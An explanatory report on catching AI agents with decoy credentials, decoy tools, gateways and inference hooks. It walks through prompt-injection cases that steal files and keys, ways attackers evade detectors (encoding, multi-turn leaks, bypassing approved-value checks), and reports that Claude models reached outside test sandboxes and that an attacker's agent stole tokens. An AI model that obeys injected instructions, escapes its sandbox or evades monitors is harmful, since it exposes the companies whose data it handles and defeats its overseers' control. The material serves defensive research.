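Encryption also limits monitoring. Most web traffic uses HTTPS, so the gateway can log which host the agent contacts but not what it requests. The gateway can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, but only if the agent's environment trusts the gateway's certificate. Alternatively, the agent can have a dedicated tool for each job, with a program outside its environment making the authenticated request. This second method suits the accounts assistant because the log can then contain "read attachment" or "look up supplier" instead of just a host name.

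Anthropic uses a similar design in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user shares. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Each session gets its own token, which has narrower permissions and can be cancelled separately from the user's login. Tool calls pass through proxies that enforce rules about files and network access and can inspect a tool's results before the model receives them.

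The design had a flaw that an outside researcher reported to Anthropic. Cowork blocked outbound traffic except to approved addresses, which included Anthropic's own API because the product can't work without it. The attack began with a file in the user's shared folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file service with that key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

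Anthropic's fix was to add a second proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. A gateway therefore needs to check both whose credential a request carries and where it is going. NVIDIA describes a related method in its OpenShell software. When an agent calls a model, a router outside the agent's environment removes any credential the agent supplied and inserts the real one.

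These checks can accidentally disable a decoy. Suppose the accounts assistant tries the decoy AWS key. If the gateway removes the key or blocks the connection, the request never reaches AWS, so CloudTrail records nothing and the company gets no alert from it. The gateway should therefore keep a list of decoy keys and raise the alarm itself. Another option is Snare, a set of decoys for AI agents described in *Honeypots for AI Agents*. Its AWS decoy raises the alarm when a program on the machine looks up the key, before any request goes to AWS.

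Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. In August 2026, after incidents in its cyber evaluations, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledged that those tests had relied largely on how the environment was configured, and also needed monitoring that could intervene in real time. The evaluations were separate from Cowork, but they show that even a developer experienced in containment can rely too heavily on one barrier.

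Anthropic points out that even a complete log may not reveal an attack, because a manipulated agent's calls are authorised. Decoys can help reveal such attacks, and Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines decoys with inference hooks, which are checks attached to the model's calls that can stop the agent.

### Tracing the accounts assistant

Suppose the company runs the accounts assistant in a container that can reach only a gateway. The gateway holds the real credentials for the mailbox, the supplier database and cloud storage, and identifies the assistant by a token that no other agent has. The assistant can also run short scripts to read spreadsheets. The company has put a decoy AWS key in a storage folder named "IT handover" and added a decoy tool, secrets_vault_read, to the assistant's tool list.

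Then the invoice with the hidden text arrives, and this time the text also tells the assistant to send any passwords and access keys it finds to an outside address. If the assistant follows the instruction as far as it can, the gateway's log might look like this. Every entry also includes the time, the agent's name and the task number.

| What happens | Log entry | How suspicious is it? |
|---|---|---|
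| The clerk starts the task | Session opened on behalf of the clerk | Normal |
| The assistant opens the invoice | Mail: read attachment, allowed | Normal, although the hidden text is now in the model's input |
| It looks up the supplier | Supplier database: look up one record, allowed | Normal |
| It searches storage for "password" and "access key" | Storage: search all folders, allowed, with the search terms | Odd for invoice work, but within its permissions |
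| It opens the decoy file | Storage: read file in "IT handover", allowed, decoy read | Worth checking against the earlier entries |
| It calls the decoy tool | secrets_vault_read: called with the argument "aws-admin", decoy used | Strong sign of misuse |
| Its script tries the decoy key | Outbound request to AWS, decoy key recognised, refused | Strong sign of misuse |
| It tries to e-mail the file | Mail: send to unknown recipient, refused | Strong when read with the earlier entries |

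The task number links the entries, so an investigator can trace the decoy back to the invoice. The company has to create that number itself. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the current version of MCP has no sessions of its own, and a server that needs to connect several requests has to issue an identifier.

The fifth entry depends on the assistant having permission to read outside its filing folder, which is slightly odd. If it could read only that folder, the gateway would refuse the search and the assistant would never find the decoy. The refusal would still be useful evidence, and the real files would be safer. A company that also wants the decoy can give the assistant access to one more folder, "IT handover", provided that folder contains nothing real.

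The gateway has to decrypt the request to recognise the decoy key in the seventh entry. Without decryption, it can detect only an attempt to contact AWS, which it can still refuse and record. It could also search outgoing e-mails for the decoy's text. Anthropic used a similar idea after its Claude Code exercise. Staff had posted the malicious prompt in an internal chat, then realised that some of the company's agents read that chat, so they added a unique string to the thread that would let them notice if an agent picked it up. But a simple search for a decoy's text is easy to evade by encoding the text, as the prompt in that exercise told Claude to do with the credentials before sending them.

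The attacker's instructions determine how many of the table's entries appear in practice. If they ask the agent only to e-mail keys, the sixth and seventh entries may never appear. In Microsoft's invoice attack, the only clue would be the invoice summary in the arguments passed to the bank-checking tool, and the gateway would catch it only if the company had limited what that tool may receive.

### When several agents share an account

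These measures are less useful if the company doesn't give each agent its own identity. Suppose the accounts assistant, a travel-booking agent and a reporting agent all use one account named "office-agents". When one of them opens the decoy file, the log shows only that name. An investigator can compare the time with each agent's own records, but may still be unable to tell which agent opened the file if all three were busy. A manipulated agent might also be able to alter records kept on its own machine. If the company revokes the account, all three agents stop.

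The account also needs every permission that any of the three agents needs. Acalvio warns that reusing service accounts in this way increases the damage a manipulated agent can do. It also weakens the gateway's checks. With separate accounts, the gateway could stop the accounts assistant from e-mailing anyone except known suppliers. A shared account needs a looser rule because the travel agent has to write to hotels, so the last request in the table might go through.

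Decoys also work less well, because a decoy now has to be something that none of the three agents needs. If the reporting agent indexes all of cloud storage every night, it will open the decoy file each time. The company would probably start to ignore reads by "office-agents", including the one by the manipulated assistant.

A similar confusion arises when an agent works through a person's account. *Honeypots for AI Agents* notes that agents in code editors usually run with the developer's own permissions, so a system's log may not distinguish the developer from the agent. Developers who share a machine might also find a decoy key and use it for real work. A separate environment for the agent avoids this. Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's, and suggests the answer may be a blend. The most useful log entry for an investigator names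 both the agent and the person it is working for.

An agent's identity can also get lost between systems. Some MCP servers accept a token issued for another service and pass it on unchanged, although the MCP specification forbids this. According to Model Context Protocol, such a server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the next system's log may show the wrong source for the request.

A gateway can cause the same problem if it uses a single database account for every agent. The accounts assistant then appears in the gateway's log, but the database's log shows only the gateway. The company can give the gateway a different database credential for each agent, or attach a request number that appears in both logs. Likewise, if all the agents reach storage through one gateway account, an alert from a decoy bucket can't show which agent opened it.

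## Do decoys catch an organisation's own agents?

An organisation's own agent might touch a decoy because an attacker has manipulated it, or because it has gone beyond its task unprompted. Two papers from mid-2026 tested decoys against manipulation, and a December 2026 study by Anthropic is closer to the unprompted case. In both papers decoys caught some manipulated agents, but other checks ran alongside them and accounted for most of the detections in the headline figures.

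### Decoy tools and approved values

Most defences against indirect prompt injection try to keep the model from obeying hidden instructions. When one fails, the operator gets no sign of it. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) therefore argue for detecting manipulated agents as well as preventing manipulation. Their program, also called AgentShield, monitors an agent's tool calls and their arguments and ignores the text the agent reads.

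AgentShield checks each tool call in three ways before the tool runs. It adds three decoy tools to the agent's list, named export_all_user_data, exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server and system_admin_console, and raises an alarm if the agent calls one. It also places five decoy credentials in the agent's environment, including an API key and an administrator's password, and searches the arguments of every call for them. The third check compares some arguments with a list of approved values and flags calls such as a transfer to an unknown bank account or an e-mail to an unapproved domain. This check monitors the tools the agent uses every day, much as a gateway does, and doesn't involve a decoy.

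Rassul and Rashid chose blatant tool names so that no harmless agent would pick one by mistake, whereas Zeltser advised names that sound like the company's own services.

AgentShield was tested in AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates banking, messaging, travel booking and office work. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as sending $50 to Alice, and one of its tools returns data containing hidden instructions. The main test used 128 attacks in English, Arabic, Kurdish and a mixture of English and Kurdish. Each attack ran in all four environments, for a total of 512 runs per model.

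| Model | Attack runs with an alarm | Alarms from decoy tools | Alarms from approved-value check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

The overall alarm rates look low mainly because the models ignored most of the attacks, leaving AgentShield nothing to detect. AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini obeyed (90.7 per cent) and all 125 that GPT-5-mini obeyed. The other two models obeyed too few attacks to give a useful rate.

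Those high rates are for the whole system. Over all 2,048 attack runs, the decoy tools raised 82 alarms and the approved-value check raised 458. The paper doesn't report how many of the obeyed attacks the decoys would have caught alone, but the number would likely be small. For example, one attack tells the agent to send $500 to a different bank account, and another tells it to e-mail all the user's contacts to a stranger. The agent can do both with its real tools, so it has no reason to try a decoy, but the unknown account and address both fail the approved-value check.

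According to Rassul and Rashid, the decoy credentials never fired in the standard tests, because AgentDojo's agents work through tools and don't browse the files where credentials would be. They did fire in attacks written to steal credentials, but the paper gives no count. The paper also contradicts itself. A later passage describes the decoy credentials as the only layer that fired on Llama 3.3, but the results table lists 105 alarms from the approved-value check on that model.

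The number of successful attacks is a bigger problem. In another experiment with the same number of runs and no defence, attacks succeeded 10.0 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and never on GPT-5-mini. That would be about 51 successes and none, instead of 129 and 125. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but Rassul and Rashid may have used a looser definition of an obeyed attack for the detection rates. If that definition included setting off one of AgentShield's own checks, the 100 per cent figure would be partly circular.

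Some alarms also came from attacks that failed. On Llama 3.3, attacks succeeded in only about 9 of 512 runs, but AgentShield raised an alarm in about 132. These extra alarms may well be useful, since an agent that attempts a forbidden transfer is following the attacker's instructions even if the transfer fails.

### Attackers who know about the traps

Rassul and Rashid wrote another 48 attacks to get around AgentShield. In some, the attacker knew only that the agent had some defence. In others, the attacker knew the names of the decoy tools, and in the rest, the attacker knew how all three checks worked. They ran each attack three times in each of three languages on every model.

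AgentShield detected all 43 attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, and no attacks succeeded on GPT-5-mini. The paper's claim of "zero evasion on commercial models" is therefore based on 43 attacks on one small model. Even if those attacks were independent, the true miss rate could be up to about 7 per cent. On the two open-weight models, AgentShield missed 7 of 41 successful attacks. In five of these, Llama added spaces to bank account numbers, which broke the exact comparison with the approved list. In the other two, DeepSeek put stolen credentials into a password-change field that AgentShield didn't check.

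The paper also reports that agents called decoy tools 87 times even after a warning that the tools were traps. This looks like a mistake, because 87 is the total for all the evasive attacks. One of those attacks told the agent to run export_all_user_data by name, which an attacker who knew the decoys would be unlikely to do, so the figure is weak evidence of whether a warning works.

Each of these attacks still left a trace that AgentShield could detect. But Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that an attack that uses approved tools, valid values and approved recipients gets past every check. Microsoft's invoice attack is an example, because the agent sends the stolen summary to a checking service it is supposed to use.

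The results may not carry over to current agents either. All four models are well behind the strongest of late 2026. The researchers also wrote the attacks themselves, and an automated search might find stronger ones. They also tried InjecAgent, another public set of injection attacks, but fewer than 1 per cent succeeded because current models usually refuse its 2024-style attacks, so AgentShield had almost nothing to detect.

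### Languages and false alarms

Watching tool calls has a clear advantage when the attack isn't in English, because a call to a decoy tool looks the same whatever language the instruction was in. Rassul and Rashid compared AgentShield with two classifiers that check incoming text for injections. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 97.5 per cent of harmless Kurdish texts and 75 per cent of harmless Arabic ones. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 rarely raised a false alarm but detected only about 1 per cent of the attacks in any language.

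AgentShield's alarm rate still varied somewhat by language. On GPT-4o-mini it was 45.3 per cent for English attacks, 39.1 for Arabic and 34.4 for Kurdish, while on the other models the rates for the three languages were closer together. These are percentages of all attacks, including any the model didn't obey, so the Kurdish rate may be lower only because the model obeyed fewer Kurdish attacks.

To count false alarms, the researchers ran AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks five times each on GPT-4o-mini, with no attacks. AgentShield raised no alarms in the 485 runs. They calculate that the true rate is probably below 0.79 per cent, but this treats the five runs of each task as independent. If each task counts once, the limit rises to about 3.8 per cent. They didn't measure false alarms on the other three models. The approved-value check is also less likely to raise false alarms in a benchmark,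 because the researchers can list every legitimate account in advance. A real accounts assistant will have to deal with new suppliers, and the check will flag each one until somebody updates the list.

Decoys can also help train another detector. A run in which the agent calls a decoy tool is almost certainly a manipulated one, so it can serve as a labelled example without human review. Rassul and Rashid used such examples to train a small statistical model on 30 features of an agent's behaviour, such as how many tools it called and whether it gathered data before writing anything. On runs from two AI models left out of its training data, the detector scored 0.990 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. But the manipulated runs in this test had all already triggered AgentShield, so the score doesn't show whether the new detector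 would catch an agent that avoids triggering AgentShield, which is when a company would most need it.

### Decoys in the model's context

AgentShield's decoy credentials were in places the benchmark's agents never looked. One solution is to put decoys in the model's context, which is all the text the model receives when it runs. Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested this in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* as part of a prototype that combines several ways of detecting credential theft.

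The prototype is meant for an agent whose context contains passwords and keys alongside web pages, e-mails and other text from outside. A hidden instruction in an e-mail could get the model to repeat a key in its reply, perhaps inside a link that sends the key to the attacker. The prototype adds decoy keys to the context before each request and searches each reply for them. The real credentials that the tools need are in a separate store, so the agent can do its job without writing out a key.

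Every decoy is in the model's context from the start, so reading one isn't a warning sign. The alarm goes off when the model repeats one. The decoy doesn't have to be a live key, because the company's own software recognises it. With the AWS decoy, by contrast, the alarm can't go off until somebody tries the key.

The decoys still have to look real, or the attacker can tell the model to ignore them. For each type of credential, the prototype counts how often each character follows another in real examples, adds random noise to the counts, and then generates new strings with similar patterns. Adding the noise, a method called differential privacy, protects the real credentials by limiting how much any one of them can influence the decoys. As Chauhan and Revankar point out, it doesn't prove that the decoys are convincing.

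They also give a formula for the chance of an alarm. Suppose the model can see r real credentials and k decoys, and the attacker gets it to reveal one at random. If β is the chance that the detector overlooks a decoy in the reply, then

chance of an alarm = k / (r + k) × (1 − β)

With 2 real credentials, 8 decoys and a miss rate of 1 per cent, the chance of an alarm is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79 per cent. This formula, like the one for a credential search, assumes a random choice. If a note in the context identifies one key as the database key, the attacker can ask for that key and the decoys are useless. If a company keeps all its real credentials out of the context, for instance with a gateway, any key that the model repeats from its context must be a decoy, and the alarm depends only on the detector.

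### Choosing the alarm threshold

A detector that searches for exact copies of a decoy needs no threshold, but it will miss a copy with a few characters changed. A more flexible detector scores each reply by how closely it resembles a leak, and someone has to choose the score that raises an alarm. Chauhan and Revankar set this threshold with split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses harmless examples to limit the rate of false alarms.

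In this made-up example, the company runs the detector on nine harmless replies that were not used to build it. The scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14, 0.21 and 0.35. The company will accept false alarms on 20 per cent of harmless replies. With n examples and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.21, and any later reply that scores higher raises an alarm.

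This works because a new harmless reply from the same kind of work is equally likely to take any rank from first to tenth when added to the nine. Its score exceeds 0.21 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 2 in 10 chance. To limit false alarms to 1 per cent, the company needs at least 99 harmless replies.

The limit holds only if new replies resemble the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If the company collects its examples in a quiet week and the accounts assistant then starts on the year-end reports, false alarms may become more common. The method also gives no guarantee about how many attacks the detector will catch.

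In a small test, Chauhan and Revankar aimed to keep 99 per cent of harmless replies below the detector's threshold. They achieved 99.8 per cent with the conformal method and 98.4 per cent without it. The detector recognised 99 per cent of leaked decoys either way, so the method's main benefit was that nobody had to adjust the threshold by hand.

### Detecting theft before the model replies

A search of the reply can miss the key if the attacker tells the model to encode it first. The prototype therefore also looks for signs of theft inside the model, before the model has produced any text. As a language model processes its input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Chauhan and Revankar tested whether the activations change when the prompt is steering the model towards a credential.

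The position of the reading matters because, in these models, each token's activations can reflect only the text before it. If a key comes early in the context and the malicious instruction comes later, the activations at the key can't reflect the instruction. The prototype instead reads activations at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed both.

It reads the last quarter of the model's layers and averages the activations over those final positions. For each layer, it then measures how far the result is from normal:

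D = √( Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / (σⱼ² + λ) )

Here zⱼ is the jth number in the averaged activations, and μⱼ and σⱼ² are its mean and variance over 500 harmless prompts. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to changes in numbers that usually vary little, and the small constant λ prevents division by a number close to zero. A small neural network combines the distances from the layers into one score, and a high score stops the model before it writes its first token.

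On a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, this method had an AUROC of 0.998, which is the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless prompt. It raised false alarms on 1.5 per cent of harmless prompts. Searching the reply for the credential had an AUROC of 0.73, and the best of the other text-based methods had 0.90, with false alarms on 9 per cent of harmless prompts. The method also kept working when the attack asked for the credential in encoded form.

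A score of 0.998 is suspiciously high, and Chauhan and Revankar warn against relying on it outside the laboratory. They knew where the credentials were in each prompt, and they haven't shown that a detector trained on one model works on another. The detector may also have partly learned to recognise prompts that mention credentials, since the harmless prompts contained ordinary tool requests and documents without secrets. A fair test would include many harmless requests about passwords and keys.

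The method also needs access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has this access, but a company that uses Claude or GPT through an API doesn't.

### Leaks over several turns

An attacker can avoid both the decoys and a search of the reply by asking for a little at a time, such as one character of a key per message. No single reply then contains anything that looks like a key. To catch this, Chauhan and Revankar keep a running score of how much each conversation has revealed.

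After each reply, a separate model compares it with the agent's real secrets and with 16 other sets of secrets. It estimates the probability, p, that the reply belongs with the real set. If the reply reveals nothing, all 17 sets are equally likely and p is 1/17. The score for the turn, in bits, is

log₂(17 × p)

The score is zero when p is 1/17, one bit when p is 2/17, and at most about 4.09 bits, when p is 1. The prototype adds up the scores and compares the total with a budget, which was 10 bits in the main test. At one bit per turn, the prototype would start removing suspicious parts of the reply on the ninth turn and block the tenth reply entirely.

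The upper limit means that a reply revealing a whole key at once scores no more than 4.09 bits, so even the worst leaks take three turns to use up the budget. The running score therefore can't replace the other detectors. It is also only an estimate, so a low total doesn't prove that little has leaked.

Chauhan and Revankar tested the score on 50 artificial conversations they had written, each with 20 turns and four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret. The running score caught 45 of them, on average at the ninth turn, while decoys alone caught 3. The running score blocked no harmless replies, but the set doesn't appear to include any conversations without an attack. The score missed conversations in which the attack came early and ended before the total reached the budget. An attacker could exploit this by starting a new conversation every few turns, unless the company carries the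 score over between conversations.

### How much the decoys contributed

The prototype's results on single-turn attacks give a rough idea of what decoys add. Chauhan and Revankar tested it on 1,000 harmless prompts and on attacks from a pool of 2,439 drawn from four public benchmarks, excluding those they had used to train the activation detector. They read activations only from small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

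| Method | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search for decoys in the reply | 30% | 0% |
| Decoy search plus a filter on incoming text | 82% | 15% |
| Prototype without activation readings | 71% | 0.8% |
| Activation readings alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

The decoy search caught fewer than a third of the attacks, even though the detector recognised almost every leaked decoy in the earlier test. Presumably most attacks didn't cause the model to write out a decoy in recognisable form. The advantage of decoys is that the search raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts (second column). The filter on incoming text increased the detection rate to 82 per cent but raised a false alarm on about one harmless prompt in seven.

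The 71 per cent for the prototype without activation readings is harder to interpret. That version has only the decoys, the search of the reply and the running score. With a budget of 10 bits, the running score can't block anything in one turn. The paper doesn't explain the better result, which must come from something else, perhaps the more flexible detector.

### The gap at the tool call

A more basic problem with using these results to judge decoys for agents is that the prototype searches the model's written replies, but not the arguments the model passes to its tools. Chauhan and Revankar exclude credentials in tool-call arguments from the study and call this a "severe structural blind spot".

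When an agent steals credentials, it often does so through the arguments of its tool calls. Suppose hidden text in an invoice tells the accounts assistant to e-mail every key it can find to an outside address. The assistant calls its mail tool with the address and the keys as arguments, then tells the clerk that it has booked the invoice. The prototype would search only the message to the clerk, which contains no keys. It would also miss an attempt to log in with a decoy, because the agent would pass the key to a tool. The activation readings might still reveal something before the call, but the paper doesn't test this.

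Chauhan and Revankar suggest searching each tool call's arguments for decoys before the call goes out. AgentShield already does this, but its decoy credentials were never triggered in the standard tests because the agents didn't come across them. Putting decoys in the model's context and searching every tool call for them would make sense, but neither paper tested that combination.

### Stopping an agent with an inference hook

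A company that buys its model from a developer can't read the model's activations, but it may be able to inspect the model's inputs with an inference hook. Anthropic launched one for Claude Enterprise, its product for large organisations, on 5 August 2026. *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* (Levi, 2026) describes it as a checkpoint where the company allows or denies each request before the model runs. The company can do the checking with software it already has, since *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hook works with products from Netskope, Palo Alto and Zscaler.

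Suppose the accounts assistant runs on Claude Enterprise and the company's server has a list of its decoys. The clerk asks the assistant to process an invoice. Before the model receives the request, the hook sends it to the company's server, which finds nothing wrong and allows it. The model reads the invoice, follows the hidden text and asks for a file that contains a decoy key. The agent's software fetches the file, but the hook sends the contents to the server before they reach the model. The server matches the key to its list and denies the request, so the model never sees the key.

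A hook that blocks the file's contents prevents the model from seeing any of the keys in it, including real ones. This could help where an alarm triggered by the use of a key would come too late.

The same rule would also stop a harmless assistant that opened the file while searching for a supplier's name. According to Teleskope, a data-security vendor, the server can only allow or deny a request, so it can't remove the decoy and let the rest through. A company could allow reads and stop the agent only when it uses the decoy, but then it matters whether the server checks the tool call before the tool runs. Constantin writes that the hook inspects tool calls, while Teleskope says it inspects tool results and doesn't inspect the model's responses, which include tool calls. If the server receives the call only when the result comes back, the tool has already run. That does little harm if the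 decoy is a powerless key, but an e-mail would already have been sent. A gateway that checks calls before they run would prevent this.

The hook also covers only some of the agents that use Claude. It works in Claude's chat product, Cowork and Claude Code, but Teleskope notes that it doesn't inspect direct traffic to Anthropic's API or Claude models running on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A company that built its own accounts assistant on the API would need to add a similar check to its own software.

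Anthropic's study of 3 December 2026 combines hooks with decoy credentials. According to its summary, the combination can detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they run. The study comes from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic lists the study under the topic "Claude for Enterprise", which suggests that the hook is the product launched in August, though the summary doesn't confirm this.

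The study's summary doesn't name the models tested or report the number of runs, the detection rate or false alarms. The word "can" means only that the method worked in some cases. Anthropic sells both the model and the hook, so an independent test would be useful.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent may exceed its scope or escape a sandbox without any attacker, although a manipulated agent may do so too. The other two studies provide little evidence about unprompted overreach. Chauhan and Revankar tested their detectors on attacks and harmless prompts, but not on agents that overstep by themselves. AgentShield's 485 harmless runs involved no attacker, and no agent touched a decoy, but these were routine tasks that the agent could finish with the tools it had. An agent is more likely to try something forbidden when it gets stuck.

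AgentShield's decoys would also be poorly suited to catching an agent that overreaches unprompted. An accounts assistant that has run out of storage space has no reason to call a tool named exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server. It might try system_admin_console, or an administrator key that appears to control storage limits. A decoy meant to catch unprompted overreach has to look useful for finishing the job, which also makes an agent more likely to use it by harmless mistake.

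The detectors that look for attacks may be less useful against an agent that oversteps on its own. There is no hidden text for a filter to find. The approved-value check might also miss an agent that raises its own storage limit and sends nothing to a stranger. The activation readings compare prompts that ask for credentials with prompts that don't, but this kind of agent starts from an ordinary prompt and may decide to use a key only after several steps of reasoning.

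Agents overstep often enough to make a test of decoys possible. In Siren, the Anthropic sandbox tests that Clubic described, recent Claude models looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios designed to tempt them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). The rate fell to about 2 per cent or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules. These figures don't measure how often decoys catch agents. Anthropic also found that the models rarely misused what they found outside. If that is typical, a decoy that raises an alarm only when used would miss much of this behaviour, and one that raises an alarm when read would catch more.

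## Do attackers' AI agents use the decoys they find?

An attacker's AI agent has good reason to try a key it finds, but it may not use a decoy. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes an agent that ignored every decoy within reach and took a real key instead.

### A laboratory with one real leak

Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, built a small web service that holds made-up records. The attacking agent's goal is to export all the records, which anyone with a valid key can do. The service has one deliberate weakness, a debugging page that shows the real key to anyone who opens it. The agent can request pages from the service, read the replies and use any key it finds, but it can't run programs on the server or reach the internet. Ghifiardi judged each attack by what the server recorded, not what the agent claimed to have done.

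In Study 1, the decoys were near the weakness but not part of it. One was a backup file containing a decoy key. The other was an old internal API, which the service's documentation listed alongside the real one. In an "adaptive" version, this fake API kept offering more pages to read, to waste the agent's time. The server would end the session if the agent used the decoy key or requested decoys twelve times.

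The agent ran on a model with 9.7 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Ghifiardi ran it once without decoys, once with the fixed decoys and once with the adaptive ones. In both sessions with decoys, the agent opened the debugging page, copied the real key and exported the records in six requests and about a minute. It never requested a decoy. In the session without decoys, it found the key but requested the export from the wrong addresses until its three minutes ran out. The attack failed only when there were no decoys, which shows how much chance can affect a single run.

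The two successful sessions also had the same random seed and used exactly 8,030 tokens each, so they may be one observation made twice. That is too little data to estimate a rate, but it is a useful counterexample to the formula for a credential search, which assumed that an intruder picks at random from everything it finds. This agent used the first key it came across, and an agent doesn't have to keep looking once it has a key that works.

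### Replacing the leak with a decoy

In Study 2, Ghifiardi put a gateway in front of the service and changed what the debugging page returned. The attacker this time was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

| Condition | What the debugging page returns | Records exported | Agent cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening alone | A "not found" error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
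| Hardening plus decoy | A decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the last condition, the gateway recognised the decoy key when the agent presented it and blocked that agent for 15 minutes. Each of the 20 trials had one session per condition, with the same task and random seed, so Ghifiardi could compare the conditions pair by pair. He used the exact McNemar test, which counts only the pairs whose outcomes differ. Between the baseline and the decoy condition, all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. If the condition made no difference, the probability of a split that one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about 2 in a million. Between hardening alone and hardening plus decoy, no pair differed.

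The error page therefore prevented theft as well as the decoy. Without the middle condition, a reader would probably have credited the decoy with stopping 20 thefts out of 20, when removing the real key is what stopped them. The decoy added detection, which let the gateway identify the agent and shut it out in 19 sessions. With hardening alone, the agent got nothing but could still try elsewhere.

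Ghifiardi concludes that hardening prevented the theft, which is true of this experiment. But the service had only one weakness, so once hardening removed it, the decoy had no theft left to stop. Real companies have weaknesses they don't know about. If the service had a second leak, the decoy would protect the records only if the agent tried it, and lost its connection, before finding the leak. A test with a second leak would show how often that happens.

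In the one session where the gateway didn't block the agent, the agent opened the debugging page but presented a key that the gateway didn't recognise. It may have copied the decoy incorrectly. An alarm on opening the page would have caught all 20 sessions, but it would also have fired for anyone who opened the page out of curiosity.

The two studies cover only one invented service and two small models. With 20 sessions, zero thefts is still compatible with a true theft rate of up to about 16 per cent. In Study 2, the agents' instructions also named the pages to look at and gave the address of the export, so the rate of 19 in 20 applies to agents that were told where to find the decoy.

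### Decoys on the path and beside it

Ghifiardi attributes the different results to where the decoys were placed. In Study 1, the agent could reach its goal without the decoys, while in Study 2 the decoy was where the agent had to look for a key.

This is plausible, but besides placement, the two studies differed in model and task, and Study 2's decoy condition had no real key to compete with the decoy. In a later run, Ghifiardi used the same 9.7-billion-parameter model that had ignored the optional decoys, and sent five attacking agents against the service with the decoy in place of the leak. Three of the five used the decoy key. In another run with a three-minute limit, none used it before time ran out. The model would evidently use a decoy, at least when it had no real key.

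Companies should put decoys where real secrets used to be. For example, a company that finds a working key in an old code repository should cancel the key and can then leave a decoy in its place.

Attackers' AI agents do search places where defenders could plant decoy credentials. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an agent that spent about two weeks attacking Perplexity, an AI search company. The attacker wanted free use of Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. Over 14 hours, the agent guessed more than 3,300 names of secret and configuration files in Perplexity's cloud storage and found nothing. At another company, it found a customer's login token in a code repository's history. The token had been deleted from the current code but still worked, and the agent used it to take control of the customer's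 workspace and obtain temporary AWS keys. Those keys did not give access to Bedrock.

There were no decoys in this account, but the agent searched for credentials in neglected places and used one as soon as it found it, which is the behavior decoys depend on. A decoy token in the repository's history would have been on its path, although the agent might still have tried the real token first. Perplexity counted 37 occasions when the agent recorded a line of attack as a dead end, and later tasks returned to 19 of them. An agent this persistent tries many more credentials than the one in Study 1, so it is more likely to hit a decoy eventually. The evidence comes from a single operation, which Perplexity could reconstruct because the attacker had left more than 10,000 files publicly accessible on its own server.

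### Tracebit's tests with larger models

Tracebit, which sells the decoys it tested, has run far more attacks than Ghifiardi and with much stronger models. It calls attackers' AI agents "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit" because its decoys were originally meant to fool people.

The tests take place in AWS accounts that Tracebit sets up to look like a company's. According to Tracebit's description of the test range, each environment has around 300 resources, including backups, secrets, working code and internal documents that refer to one another. The agent starts with limited access and has to find a way to the sensitive data. Tracebit (2026) reports that one version of the account has ten routes of attack. Tracebit puts decoys where an attacker would expect to find something useful and gives them names and contents that match their surroundings.

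*Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) summarises Tracebit's tests of ten frontier models in 951 runs. The agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. In 95.9 per cent of the runs that ended in a compromise, a decoy triggered a warning before the agent's first critical action, with a median lead of 8 minutes.

These results are compatible with Study 1, even though the agent there touched no decoys. Ghifiardi's agent found a real key on a nearby page, while Tracebit's agents had to explore an account with hundreds of resources. An agent that lists and opens whatever it can will usually come across a decoy. The results also depend on what triggers an alarm. A Tracebit decoy can be a stored secret that raises an alarm when an agent opens it, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the agent tried a stolen key.

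Tracebit also designed both the attack routes and the decoys along them, whereas a real security team doesn't know which route an intruder will take. A fairer test would have one group build the environment and another place the decoys without knowing the weaknesses. Tracebit also reports that some agents noticed the AWS environment was fake, some found access left over from earlier runs, and some completed attacks that the scoring program missed. These problems could have distorted some results in either direction.

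### A warning doesn't stop the attack

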